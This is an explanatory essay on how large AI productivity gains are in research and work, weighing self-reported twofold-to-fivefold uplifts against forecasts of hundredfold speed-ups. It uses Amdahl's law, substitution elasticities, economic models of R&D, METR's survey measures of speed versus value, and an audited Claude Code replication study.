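# How far AI productivity gains go in research and work: gains of two to five times versus orders of magnitude

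## What do "two to five times" and "orders of magnitude" mean here?

Companies, economists and independent evaluators try to measure how much more people get done when they use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as writing computer code, searching the scientific literature, analysing data and drafting text. They usually report an *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises what a person achieves compared with working without it. Someone with an uplift of two does in one day what would otherwise take two days. Heavy users tend to estimate their own uplift at between one and a half and five. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported doing tasks three times faster with AI.

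Forecasts about science are much higher. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, a tenfold increase in pace. Others speak of a hundredfold increase or more. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold speed-up is two.

One explanation of the gap combines two propositions:

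- Proposition A: AI that assists people raises their output by a modest factor, about two to five.
- Proposition B: progress that is orders of magnitude faster needs AI that runs whole workflows unaided, from choosing a problem to a checked and usable result.

Either proposition could be true without the other. Proposition A is false if people working with AI reliably produce ten times as much of value. Under Proposition B, taking people out is necessary for gains of orders of magnitude, so B is false if a field speeds up a hundredfold while scientists still direct the work. B does not imply that taking people out is enough. Fully automated research might turn out only three times faster, because experiments still take time and computers are still scarce. That result would be consistent with B but would make it much less interesting.

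### Who has drawn the contrast

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described both sizes of gain in one paragraph of *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that scientists already report being two or three times more productive, and then considered what would follow if AI could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would be speed-ups of 10 and 120 times. He connected the smaller gain to the larger ones through AI research. Today's tools help people find better algorithms and hardware, and these lead to better tools. Altman called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and granted that it differs from an AI system rewriting its own code with no people involved. He also expected progress to follow one smooth curve. His essay illustrates the size of the gap but gives little support to Proposition B, since he never argues that people have to leave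 the process before progress becomes ten times faster.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes much closer to B. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks that last days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He argues that it should be thought of as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents methods, and controls laboratory robots or tells people what to do at the bench, rather than as a tool for analysing data. He thinks AI can truly accelerate biology only by speeding up the whole research process.

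Even so, Amodei's central guess is a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one, because cells grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both are speed-ups of at least a hundredfold. He distinguishes between them because he pictures a fixed delay that intelligence cannot remove, with a great deal of work going on in parallel. A two-year delay, for example, would fit within a decade but not within a single year.

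Economists have mostly expected less. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, compare Amodei's forecast with that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity across the economy by less than one per cent over ten years. The two forecasts partly cover different things, since Acemoglu deliberately left out any effect of AI on the process of science. Agrawal and his co-authors seek a middle position, assuming that some stages of research will still need human judgement for about ten years and that the nearer gains will come from AI that augments scientists. This roughly matches Proposition A, although they do not give a multiple.

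The most direct challenge comes from people who say they have already passed the modest range. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* (2026), Andy Hall described a new lab at Stanford University in which research fellows direct AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor. Within two months the lab had completed several projects, each of which Hall thinks would have taken many months of intensive work a year earlier. He wants to reach a hundredfold gain, and he considers it essential that a person supplies the ideas and judgement and guides the agent. A is false if Hall is right about the present, and B is also false if he is right about the future.

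His evidence supports a weaker claim than his title makes. The lab has more than ten fellows, so its output doesn't measure one person's gain, and he counts finished projects even though he says the goal should be knowledge, not papers. METR looked closely at the seven people in its survey who, on at least two questions, estimated that the value of their work had increased at least tenfold. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The other four cases were doubtful or described in too little detail to judge.

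### One task, one person, one field

A phrase like "five times faster" can describe the time one task takes, the amount one person produces, or the pace at which a whole field advances. Much of the disagreement about AI productivity gains comes from confusing these measures.

When an analyst spends eight hours of a forty-hour week making charts and AI cuts that to 1.6 hours, chart-making is five times faster, but the whole week's work still takes 33.6 hours. If the analyst fills the free time with the usual mix of work, weekly output rises by a factor of 40/33.6, or about 1.2. The part of the job that AI does not speed up limits the overall gain, as described by Amdahl's law. *AI's most important number has never been measured* gives the example of a job in which a fifth of the work has to stay human, so productivity can rise at most fivefold.

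People also change what they do once AI makes some tasks easier, so personal output is harder to measure than task time. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the papers he now writes would take him five times longer without AI. These papers have more code, more plots and deeper literature searches than his old ones, but he would have left most of that out without AI. Even with AI, a paper like those he wrote in 2020 would take him nearly as long as it did then. He was still doing the hardest part of the mathematics with pen and paper.

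So is Tao's uplift five, or one? The answer depends on what the extra material is worth. *Speed uplift* measures how many times longer a given set of tasks would take without AI. *Value uplift* measures how many times more valuable a person's total output is, once the person has changed which tasks to do. In a separate note, METR (2026) gives reasons to expect a fixed order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

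"Old tasks" are what someone would do on a typical day before AI was available, and "new tasks" are what the same person does once it is. For Tao, the speedup is close to one on old tasks and five on new tasks, so the gain in value lies somewhere in between. In the survey, the median gain was also higher for speed than for value: three times for speed, and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR asked the question. All these figures are self-reported, and in an experiment METR ran in early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

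The gain is even smaller for a whole field than for one person. In Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a technical and safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, technical staff reported that their productivity had risen by a factor of about four on average. But the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than two, because researchers must test promising ideas at scale, which takes computing power as well as people. In a July analysis, METR (2026) likewise treats a researcher uplift above two as consistent with a gain in overall research and development "well short of" two.

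Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) works through the arithmetic. Suppose that everyone at an AI company worked four times faster at everything, with no more computing power for experiments. Redwood assumes that the pace of research on algorithms rises with the speed of staff to the power 0.55:

4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

It credits better algorithms with about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the other third, which carries on at its old pace:

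(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Staff who are four times faster therefore make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. The exponent is a guess. Redwood also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times faster. Redwood doubts that Anthropic's staff were four times faster in this demanding sense, and estimates that they were closer to one and a half times faster.

### A higher level or faster growth

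Two economies each produce 100 units a year and grow by 2% a year. In the first, AI raises output by 20% once, and growth continues at 2%. In the second, AI raises the growth rate to 4% without changing today's output. After ten years, they produce almost the same amount, 146 and 148 units. After 35 years, the first produces 240 and the second 395. A one-off rise in output and a lasting rise in growth can therefore be hard to tell apart in early data, even though they lead to very different levels of output later.

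This is why economists can call a factor of two transformational while AI executives talk about factors of ten. Agrawal and colleagues have the growth rate in mind. They would regard a doubling of long-run growth from 2% to 4% as transformational, given how hard even small improvements have been to achieve. They also explain how AI in science could have that effect when AI in offices might not. In their model, new ideas per year (Ȧ) depend on the existing stock of ideas (A), the number of scientists (S) and the productivity of science (ω):

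Ȧ = ω · A · S

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, ω · S. If AI doubles ω once and never improves again, knowledge grows twice as fast from then on. If AI doubles the productivity of an accountant's office once, the office produces twice as many accounts, but its output doesn't keep growing.

The result depends on the generous assumption that new ideas come more easily in exact proportion to the ideas already found. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer and a co-author cite as evidence against this that research productivity has fallen for decades while the number of researchers has grown. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a single rise in ω speeds up growth only temporarily, though the level stays higher.

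Accelerating growth can also take decades to raise output much. An earlier draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) modeled machines gradually taking over tasks in both research and production. Growth accelerated, but output was only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti attribute this slow effect to "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. The paper is still preliminary, and its numbers may change.

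### Assistant, steered agent, unaided system

Both propositions depend on how much of the work people still do, which varies widely among uses of AI. An *assistant* answers questions and produces pieces on request, while a person does the job and puts the pieces together. A *steered agent* carries out many steps by itself, but a person sets the task, corrects the agent and judges the result. An *unaided system* gets a goal and delivers a finished result with no human steering or correction in between. Proposition A covers both assistants and steered agents, since a person remains in the workflow.

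A research project looks like this under each arrangement:

| Step | What an assistant leaves to people | What a steered agent leaves to people | What an unaided system leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Picking the question, perhaps with suggestions from AI | Picking the question | Setting a broad goal |
| Design | Deciding on data and method | Fixing the method, or approving the agent's plan | Nothing |
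| Build | Gathering data and assembling code that AI helps to write | Correcting wrong turns | Nothing |
| Run | Running the analysis and repairing failures | Stepping in when something looks wrong | Nothing |
| Analyse | Interpreting the results | Checking the results and deciding what they mean | Nothing |
| Communicate | Writing, with AI polishing the text | Editing and answering for the agent's draft | Receiving the result |

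One of Hall's projects illustrates the middle column. In 2020 he and three colleagues published a study of whether sending every voter a postal ballot changes turnout or helps one party. The study relied on counties in California, Utah and Washington switching at different times. In January 2026 Hall gave the paper to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told it to reproduce the study and extend it to newer elections. The question and method were therefore already in place. In under an hour, the agent downloaded the original files, translated the code into another programming language, collected election results and census figures, ran the regressions and drafted a paper.

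Graham Straus, a doctoral student who had taken no part in the project, then redid the extension by hand and reviewed the agent's code. Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend a Published Political Science Paper?*, report that the agent reproduced the original estimates exactly and dated the switch correctly in 29 of 30 California counties. It missed several races for governor and senator in the other two states, with little effect on the main results. It did worse on requested analyses that were not in the 2020 paper. It skipped one and never calculated turnout for 2022, although it had the numbers.

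A subtler problem was that the agent dated each Californian county's switch by when the county adopted a particular state law, as the 2020 paper had done. But in 2020 California guaranteed every voter a postal ballot, so one could equally say that all its counties had switched by then. With that dating, Straus's estimate of the Democratic gain in the most demanding version of the analysis was 0.9 percentage points, against the agent's 0.3. People who steer an agent still have to notice when an old definition no longer fits.

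The speed-up in this project also depends on the comparison. Hall compares the agent's hour with the several months that the original paper took, which suggests a speed-up in the hundreds, but those months included devising the study. Hall's *The 100x Research Institution* (2026) gives a fairer comparison for the extension alone: two full days and about $1,040 for a very skilled graduate student, against less than an hour and about $10 for the agent. The agent was therefore at least sixteen times faster. However, the audit took a trained researcher several days. Anyone who needed that much checking every time would save nothing, and Hall answered "not yet" to the question of whether he could automate himself.

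Some systems fit partly in more than one column. Hall describes AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs about a hundred short machine-learning experiments overnight with nobody watching. A person still writes the research strategy and the rule for stopping, so only the middle of the workflow is unaided. Project APE, at the University of Zurich, goes further, with agents that pick a policy question, find the data, run the analysis and write the paper. Amodei's virtual biologist would count as unaided even if people did its laboratory work, provided that they carried out its instructions and did not correct its plans.

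## Why does speeding up part of a job give only a limited gain?

Amdahl's law is the general formula for cases like the analyst's, where AI speeds up only part of the week's work. Computer scientists use the law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time. AI makes a share p of the job k times faster and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/k. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the total speed-up:

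total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the total speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). Better AI cannot raise that limit unless it also takes over more of the job.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up (p) | Total speed-up if that share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
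| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last column gives the simplest argument for both propositions. If AI did its share instantly, a twofold to fivefold gain would mean people still did between half and a fifth of the original work. For a hundredfold gain, they could do at most 1% of it, or 24 minutes of a forty-hour week. Those 24 minutes would also have to cover any new work that AI creates, such as writing instructions and checking results. If AI does 90% of a job instantly but checking its output takes 5% of the original time, the gain is 6.7 times rather than 10 times.

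Amdahl's law doesn't quite establish Proposition B. For a given overall gain, it limits how long the slow steps can take, whether or not people do them. Someone who spends 24 minutes correcting an agent on work that used to take a 40-hour week is still steering it, and could reach a hundredfold gain.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over soldering at one stage of production in a motor factory. The researchers calculated that this stage could handle 81 to 99% more motors in the same time. But the stage had accounted for only about a tenth of the 53 minutes that each motor takes, so they estimated that the whole process would speed up by about 5%. Even if the robot had finished the stage instantly, the whole process would have sped up by only 11%.

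### When cheap work can replace slow work

Amdahl's law assumes that every finished project needs the same amount of each step, but in real projects people can often do more of one step and less of another. A chemist might spend half her time on computer simulations and half on experiments. If simulations become a hundred times faster, and each result still needs one simulation and one experiment, her output can at most double. But she could also simulate thousands of compounds and test only the most promising. Fewer of her experiments would fail, so the extra simulations would partly make up for the experiments she has no time to run.

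Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It enters a more general formula for uplift:

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the uplift, β is the share of time that the sped-up tasks took before AI, and g is the factor by which AI speeds them up. β and g correspond to p and k in Amdahl's law. σ measures how easily extra sped-up work can substitute for other work. The formula assumes that people divide their time to maximize output. Tom Cunningham derives it for large language models (LLMs) in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026). Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's July analysis, uses it to interpret the growth in Anthropic's code output.

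At σ = 0 both exponents become −1, and the formula turns into Amdahl's law:

U = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

The outer exponent would be 1/0 at σ = 1, so we take the limit as σ approaches 1. When σ is very close to 1, g^(σ−1) is approximately 1 + (σ−1) · ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The square bracket is then about 1 + (σ−1) · β · ln g. In the limit, raising that to the power 1/(σ−1) gives e^(β · ln g), which is g^β.

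The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of σ. The table covers the case where the sped-up tasks used to take half of someone's time (β = 0.5).

| σ | Uplift when those tasks become 100 times faster | Uplift when they become instant | Share of time spent on them once they are 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4 | 9% |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | No limit | 99% |

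The gain has a ceiling only when σ is below 1. That ceiling is (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)), which is the Amdahl limit when σ is 0 and the square of that limit when σ is 0.5. At σ = 0.5, people could keep 10% of their original work and still approach a hundredfold gain, whereas under Amdahl's law they could keep only 1%. So whether assistance can yield only modest multiples depends on how replaceable the slow steps are and how much time they take.

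Cunningham shows that the gain lies between Amdahl's figure and g, provided that people divide their time well. The range can be very wide. If AI makes tasks that took 10% of someone's time five times faster, output rises by 8.7% at σ = 0, by 17.5% at σ = 1 and by 40% at σ = 2. If those tasks could fully replace everything else the person does, output would rise by 400%.

The gain also depends on whether the 10% is measured before or after someone gets AI. Suppose someone spends 10% of their time on the faster tasks after getting AI. For every 90 hours of other work, these tasks now take 10 hours but would once have taken 50. If the mix of work stays the same, output that used to take 140 hours now takes 100, so the gain is 40% rather than 8.7%.

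The rows for a hundredfold speed-up are also less certain than they look, because σ may change as tasks get faster. Cunningham gives the example of a technology that cuts the price of gold by 99% by turning lead into gold. Gold hardly competes with steel or bronze at today's price, but it might if it became cheap enough. A measurement of σ made before the price fell would not reflect this. For large time savings, he would rather trace how much time people spend on a task at each successive speed than assume a single value of σ.

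### How much of research would AI have to take over?

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) applies this reasoning to science and technology in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among research tasks, some for machines and some for people, to make the most progress. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest.

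Jones measures the strength of these bottlenecks with a number θ (theta), which corresponds to σ through σ = 1/(1 − θ). He often uses θ = −1, which is the same as σ = 0.5. Labour makes up about two-thirds of spending on research and development, so he takes the machines' share to be one-third. If every machine became infinitely productive and people kept all their present tasks, progress would speed up by:

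(1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25

Much of that third pays for things that AI cannot replace, such as buildings, materials and particle accelerators. If AI accounts for only half of that third, the limit falls to (1 − 1/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

Jones compares θ = −1 to Amdahl's law because both average task speeds in the same way. With a machine share of one-third, Amdahl's law would cap the gain at 1.5. The limit in his model is higher because the laboratory can shift spending towards the tasks that hold it back.

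Gains can be much larger once AI takes over tasks that researchers now do. If people keep a fraction ρ of their current tasks and machines become infinitely good at the rest, progress speeds up by a factor of (2/3 × ρ)^(−2).

| Share of researchers' present tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 85% | 100 |
| 90% | 225 |

Jones's model therefore supports a weaker version of Proposition B. A hundredfold gain would require AI to do at least 85% of what researchers do now, but not all of it. Real AI would need to do more than that minimum, because the table assumes machines of unlimited ability. In the model, widening the range of tasks AI can do also helps more than making it much better at a few. For a tenfold gain, Jones calculates that machines would have to become about 100 times more productive if AI took over 60% of researchers'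 tasks, but only about ten times more productive if it took over 80%.

In one of Jones's examples, machines begin with half of all research tasks and then take over the rest, keeping the same average advantage over people. Even this full automation speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.25. If the machines had been barely worth using at the start, progress would not speed up at all.

These figures measure progress per dollar at the moment when AI improves. Later gains could be smaller if discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. The figures also depend heavily on θ. At θ = −0.5, AI would have to take over only 68% of researchers' tasks to make a hundredfold gain possible. Jones bases the value of −1 partly on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one.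 But they looked at how the contributions of different people combine, and machines may combine with people differently.

Jones expects the gain to vary by field. He believes extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. He expects much smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments make up a large share of the work.

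### What people do with the time they save

A slow step can limit the quality of the result as well as the speed of the work. In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of production after the seal. In this model, the value of a product depends on the quality of every task, multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the whole product.

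*The O-Ring Theory of DevOps* (2015), an article that applies the O-ring model to software teams, gives an example with ten tasks, where perfect work would produce an output of 10. Output falls to 9.0 if the quality of every task is 99%, and to 3.5 if it is 90%.

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb examine what happens when machines take over some of these tasks. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so every task a machine takes over leaves more time for the others. Suppose a worker does all ten tasks at 90% quality. A machine then takes over five of them at 99%. The worker has twice as long for each of the other five and raises their quality to 95%. Output rises from 3.5 to 7.4, slightly more than double. If the machine's quality is only 80%, output falls from 3.5 to 2.5, even though the worker does the remaining tasks better than before.

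A machine can thus be good at a task and still not be worth using. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task also changes the benefit of automating others, so firms may need to automate several tasks at once, and adoption can come in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. Workers can earn more under partial automation because the tasks they keep become more valuable. David Autor similarly argued in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that cheaper or more reliable machine steps raise the value of the remaining human steps.

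Amdahl's law leaves out this improvement in quality, so it can understate what people gain from AI. But the gain from better quality is also limited. In the ten-task example, doing every task perfectly would be worth only 2.9 times as much as doing every task at 90%. To gain more than that, people would have to make more of the product or make a better product.

### What happened when calculation became almost free

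In the nineteenth century, clerks did most calculations by hand. William Nordhaus (2007) estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that by 2006 computing was between about 2 trillion and 73 trillion times better than manual calculation, depending on whether the measure is speed, price or labour cost.

Mechanical calculators produced only a small part of the gain. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk using one of its adding machines could add up a column of figures in a minute and a half instead of nine minutes, six times as fast. By the 1930s, mechanical calculators had improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten. Nearly all the rest of the gain came after about 1945, with electronic components and stored programs. A clerk had to enter every number and press every key, so a faster adding machine could help only so much. A computer with a stored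 program could carry out a long series of calculations without anyone touching it. For this one task, the history fits both propositions well, although the new electronics also made each step far faster.

For society as a whole, the gain was far smaller. Jones (2026) points out in *AI in Research & Development* that income per person in the United States is now about 18 to 20 times higher than in 1870, and many inventions besides the computer contributed to that. Nordhaus explains that the benefit from one kind of equipment depends roughly on its share of all capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other assets used in production. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of capital in the United States in 1945. Under the constant-elasticity formula, if a task takes 0.1% of people's time and becomes a billion times faster, output rises by only about 2%, even at σ = 1, where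 the gain has no ceiling.

By 2000, however, the share had risen to 2.3%, which is evidence against a low σ. If calculation could do little to replace other kinds of work, we would expect people to spend a smaller share of their resources on it as it became cheaper. Instead, they found new uses for it, such as simulating the weather and producing images from medical scans. The figures are too broad to give a value for σ, since they include software and office equipment that do much more than calculate. Still, they suggest that a limit based on the office work of 1945 would have been too low, although the change took more than half a century.

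Jones, an economist, says that inverting the matrix for a single large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Yet he sees no comparable acceleration in economists' understanding of the economy, though this is only an impression and he doesn't try to measure how fast economics has advanced. He also cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who found that computers had transformed important tasks in particle physics while people still did a large share of the research. One reason may be that new tools create new tasks for people.

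### Cheaper steps and fewer drugs

Drug research is a harder test because the goal is a treatment that works in patients. Jones explains that to develop a cancer drug, researchers may have to identify a mutation that drives the disease and work out the structure and function of the protein involved. Then they have to find a compound that disrupts the process without causing too many side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people.

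AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one of these steps vastly faster. Jones doubts that this alone speeds up drug development very much. In his 2026 talk, he said that discovering a promising protein or material is often only the beginning of the research. GNoME, another DeepMind system, suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known, but researchers still have to make them and find out which are useful.

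The longer history of drug research seems to be even stronger evidence against the idea that faster steps bring faster progress. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues pointed out that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen for decades, even though many individual steps had become far cheaper.

Amdahl's law can explain why the cheaper steps helped so little, but it cannot explain the decline, because in its formula speeding up one step never makes the whole job slower. Something else must have made new drugs more expensive to find, such as stricter testing or the need to improve on the good drugs that already exist. Jones's model allows for research to get harder as a field advances. Without the cheaper steps, the decline might have been steeper. Drug research is therefore good evidence that enormous gains in some steps need not speed up the whole job, but it is a poor guide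 to how much those gains helped.

### Can people reorganise work to escape the limit?

The main objection to treating the limit as fixed is that Amdahl's law assumes the work keeps the same steps it had before AI. But a company can combine steps, drop some of them or build a new process around whatever AI now does quickly.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does only one of these steps, a person has to check the output before moving on. But AI could also do the three middle steps in a row, with one human check at the end. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the report takes the same effort however many of the earlier steps AI did. A company might then give AI a step that a person would do better,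 just to avoid another check.

Suppose a project has five steps, each of which takes a person eight hours. AI can do all five in almost no time, and a person takes two hours to do each check. If a check finds a mistake, AI starts again and the person checks again. The table compares checking each step separately with checking only the final result.

| Chance that AI gets each step right | Speed-up with a check after every step | Speed-up with one check at the end |
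|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 12 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 19 |

With a check after every step, the gain stays between two and four times across this range of reliability. If the work is checked only once, raising AI's success rate per step from 70% to 90% increases the gain from about three times to twelve. At 50%, all five steps succeed only about 3% of the time, so using a single check is worse than doing everything by hand. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect better AI to have little effect until it is reliable enough for longer chains of steps, and then a large effect. If they are right, modest gains today could be a poor guide to what slightly better AI will achieve.

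Researchers found some evidence that people chain steps together when they use AI. They combined ratings of which tasks AI can do, records of the tasks for which people use Anthropic's models, and two sources on the order in which workers perform their tasks. The steps that people hand to AI tend to come one after another, and a given kind of step is more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it do. When the steps that suit AI are scattered through a process, people hand over fewer of them. These patterns are what one would expect from chaining, but they don't measure how much more anyone produces as a result. The researchers also had to use a language model to order the tasks of many occupations, although they got similar results from business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves.

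The assumption about checking is the most doubtful part of the argument. A report can look fine even when the analysis behind it contains a mistake. Straus, for example, needed several days to audit Claude Code's political science paper. If longer chains take longer to check, much of the advantage disappears.

Reorganisation can also be very slow. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied how the American telephone company AT&T replaced its operators with mechanical switches. Inventors had developed the technology in the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s, and the process took nearly a century. Operators once made up more than half of the company's workforce, and almost every other part of the business depended on how they worked, so AT&T first had to adapt both the company and the switches.

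Reorganising the work gets past the limit when people can replace the slow steps with more of the fast ones, drop them, or cover a long chain of work with one quick check. The limit remains when every new result still needs a step of fixed length, such as a clinical trial that follows patients for years. Even a successful reorganisation leaves a new limit. In the five-step project, AI that never made a mistake would still need one two-hour check for every forty hours of work, so the gain could not exceed 20 times. A hundredfold gain would require a check of 24 minutes or less. A mathematical proof that a computer can verify might meet that condition, but few other research results are so easy to check.

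## How should a productivity gain from AI be measured?

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep the same mix of work after AI speeds some of it up, while the more general formula lets the mix change. Similarly, anyone who measures a real gain by comparing a week with AI to a week without it has to choose which week's tasks to time. In one of METR's examples, the same improvement is a gain of either 67% or 200%, depending on this choice.

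### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Suppose a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests.

METR calculates the gain in three ways:

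- **Uplift on old tasks** uses the old day's work. Four documents and four pull requests used to take eight hours and now take six, so the gain is 8/6, or +33%.
- **Uplift on new tasks** uses the new day's work. Four documents and eight pull requests take eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, so the gain is 12/8, or +50%.
- **Uplift in value** compares what the two days' output is worth. METR supposes that value equals √(documents × pull requests), which rewards a balance between them. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, or +41%.

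The differences between the three measures grow as AI gets faster. In METR's stronger example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour with or without it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Hours for the old day's work | 8 | 4.8 |
| Hours for the new day's work | 24 | 8 |
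| Value, √(documents × pull requests) | 1.8 | 4 |

The gain is now +67% on old tasks, +124% in value and +200% on new tasks. If pull requests became a hundred times faster, the gain would be about 2 times on old tasks, 10 times in value and 50 times on new tasks. The lowest figure matches Amdahl's law, which also assumes the old mix of work. The same engineer's results could therefore seem to confirm or refute Proposition A, depending on the measure.

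The gain in value lies between the other two measures because the engineer chooses which work to do. With AI, the old day's work takes 4.8 hours, so the engineer could do 1.67 times as much of everything in eight hours. An engineer who prefers a different mix must get at least as much value from it, so value rises by at least 67%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 24 hours, so the engineer could have done a third of it in eight hours. The engineer chose other work instead, which must have been worth at least a third as much as the new day's work, so value at most triples.

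*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general result, which comes from the economics of the cost of living. When prices fall, economists estimate larger savings when they base the estimate on the goods people buy now than when they base it on the goods people used to buy.

The proof assumes that people divide their time to produce as much value as they can, and that they know how much AI helps with each task. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. These assumptions often fail. If a team has little use for extra output, the value of its work may rise by even less than the uplift on old tasks. People also misjudge how much AI helps, or use it now because they hope to be better at it later. METR accepts that such habits could even make the uplift on new tasks lower than the uplift on old ones.

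### Cadillac tasks

METR's researchers use the term *Cadillac task* for work that someone does only because AI has reduced the time it takes. Cunningham and Whitfill write, for example, that one of them began building personal apps once Claude Code could produce a working one from a single request. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes. But he had built almost none before, even after earlier AI tools had reduced the effort, so he can't have valued such apps very highly.

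Such tasks let someone truthfully report a tenfold speed-up while producing little more of value. Suppose a researcher spends 28 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI does not speed up. In the other twelve hours she makes twelve interactive charts with AI, each of which would take 31 hours by hand. Without AI, her week's work would take:

28 + (12 × 31) = 400 hours

She is ten times faster at what she now does. But suppose she would not have bothered with any chart that took more than two hours. Each chart is then worth at most two hours of her ordinary work, and her whole week is worth at most:

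28 + (12 × 2) = 52 hours

The gain in value is at most 30%. Her uplift on old tasks is zero, because she never used to make these charts.

Some evidence suggests that people use AI to do a lot of work they would otherwise have skipped. In an internal survey at Anthropic, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. One METR employee went through eight of their own pull requests and found that work they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated hours. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one quick check.

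Work like this still has some value. Kwa reasons that if AI makes a minor task 25 times faster and someone sensibly chooses to do it, an hour spent on it with AI must be worth at least an hour of their core work. Each hour the task would have taken by hand is therefore worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of core work.

New work can also be worth far more than that minimum. If a scientist never spent 400 hours building a tool by hand, we can infer only that it was worth less to her than 400 hours of other work, and it might have been worth 300. Because of Cadillac tasks, a tenfold speed-up can come with a small gain in value, but the gain may not be small in any particular case.

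### What people say about their own gains

METR designed its survey of technical workers to separate speed from value. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR found most of them through the code-hosting site GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's professional contacts. It paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200.

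The organization that ran the survey got responses from only about 2% of the people it emailed, though its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. The sample may therefore overrepresent people with unusual views about AI or a special interest in it.

METR asked one question about speed and three about value. For example, it asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need to replace the respondent.

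Cadillac tasks could explain why the median gain was higher for speed (3) than for value (1.4 to 2), but METR had expected a larger gap. An academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take 30 times longer without AI has a speed uplift of 3.9 from that alone. One possible reason the gap was small is that people often think about speed even when asked about value. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent, as two of the value questions produced different figures even though METR had worded them to produce about the same one.

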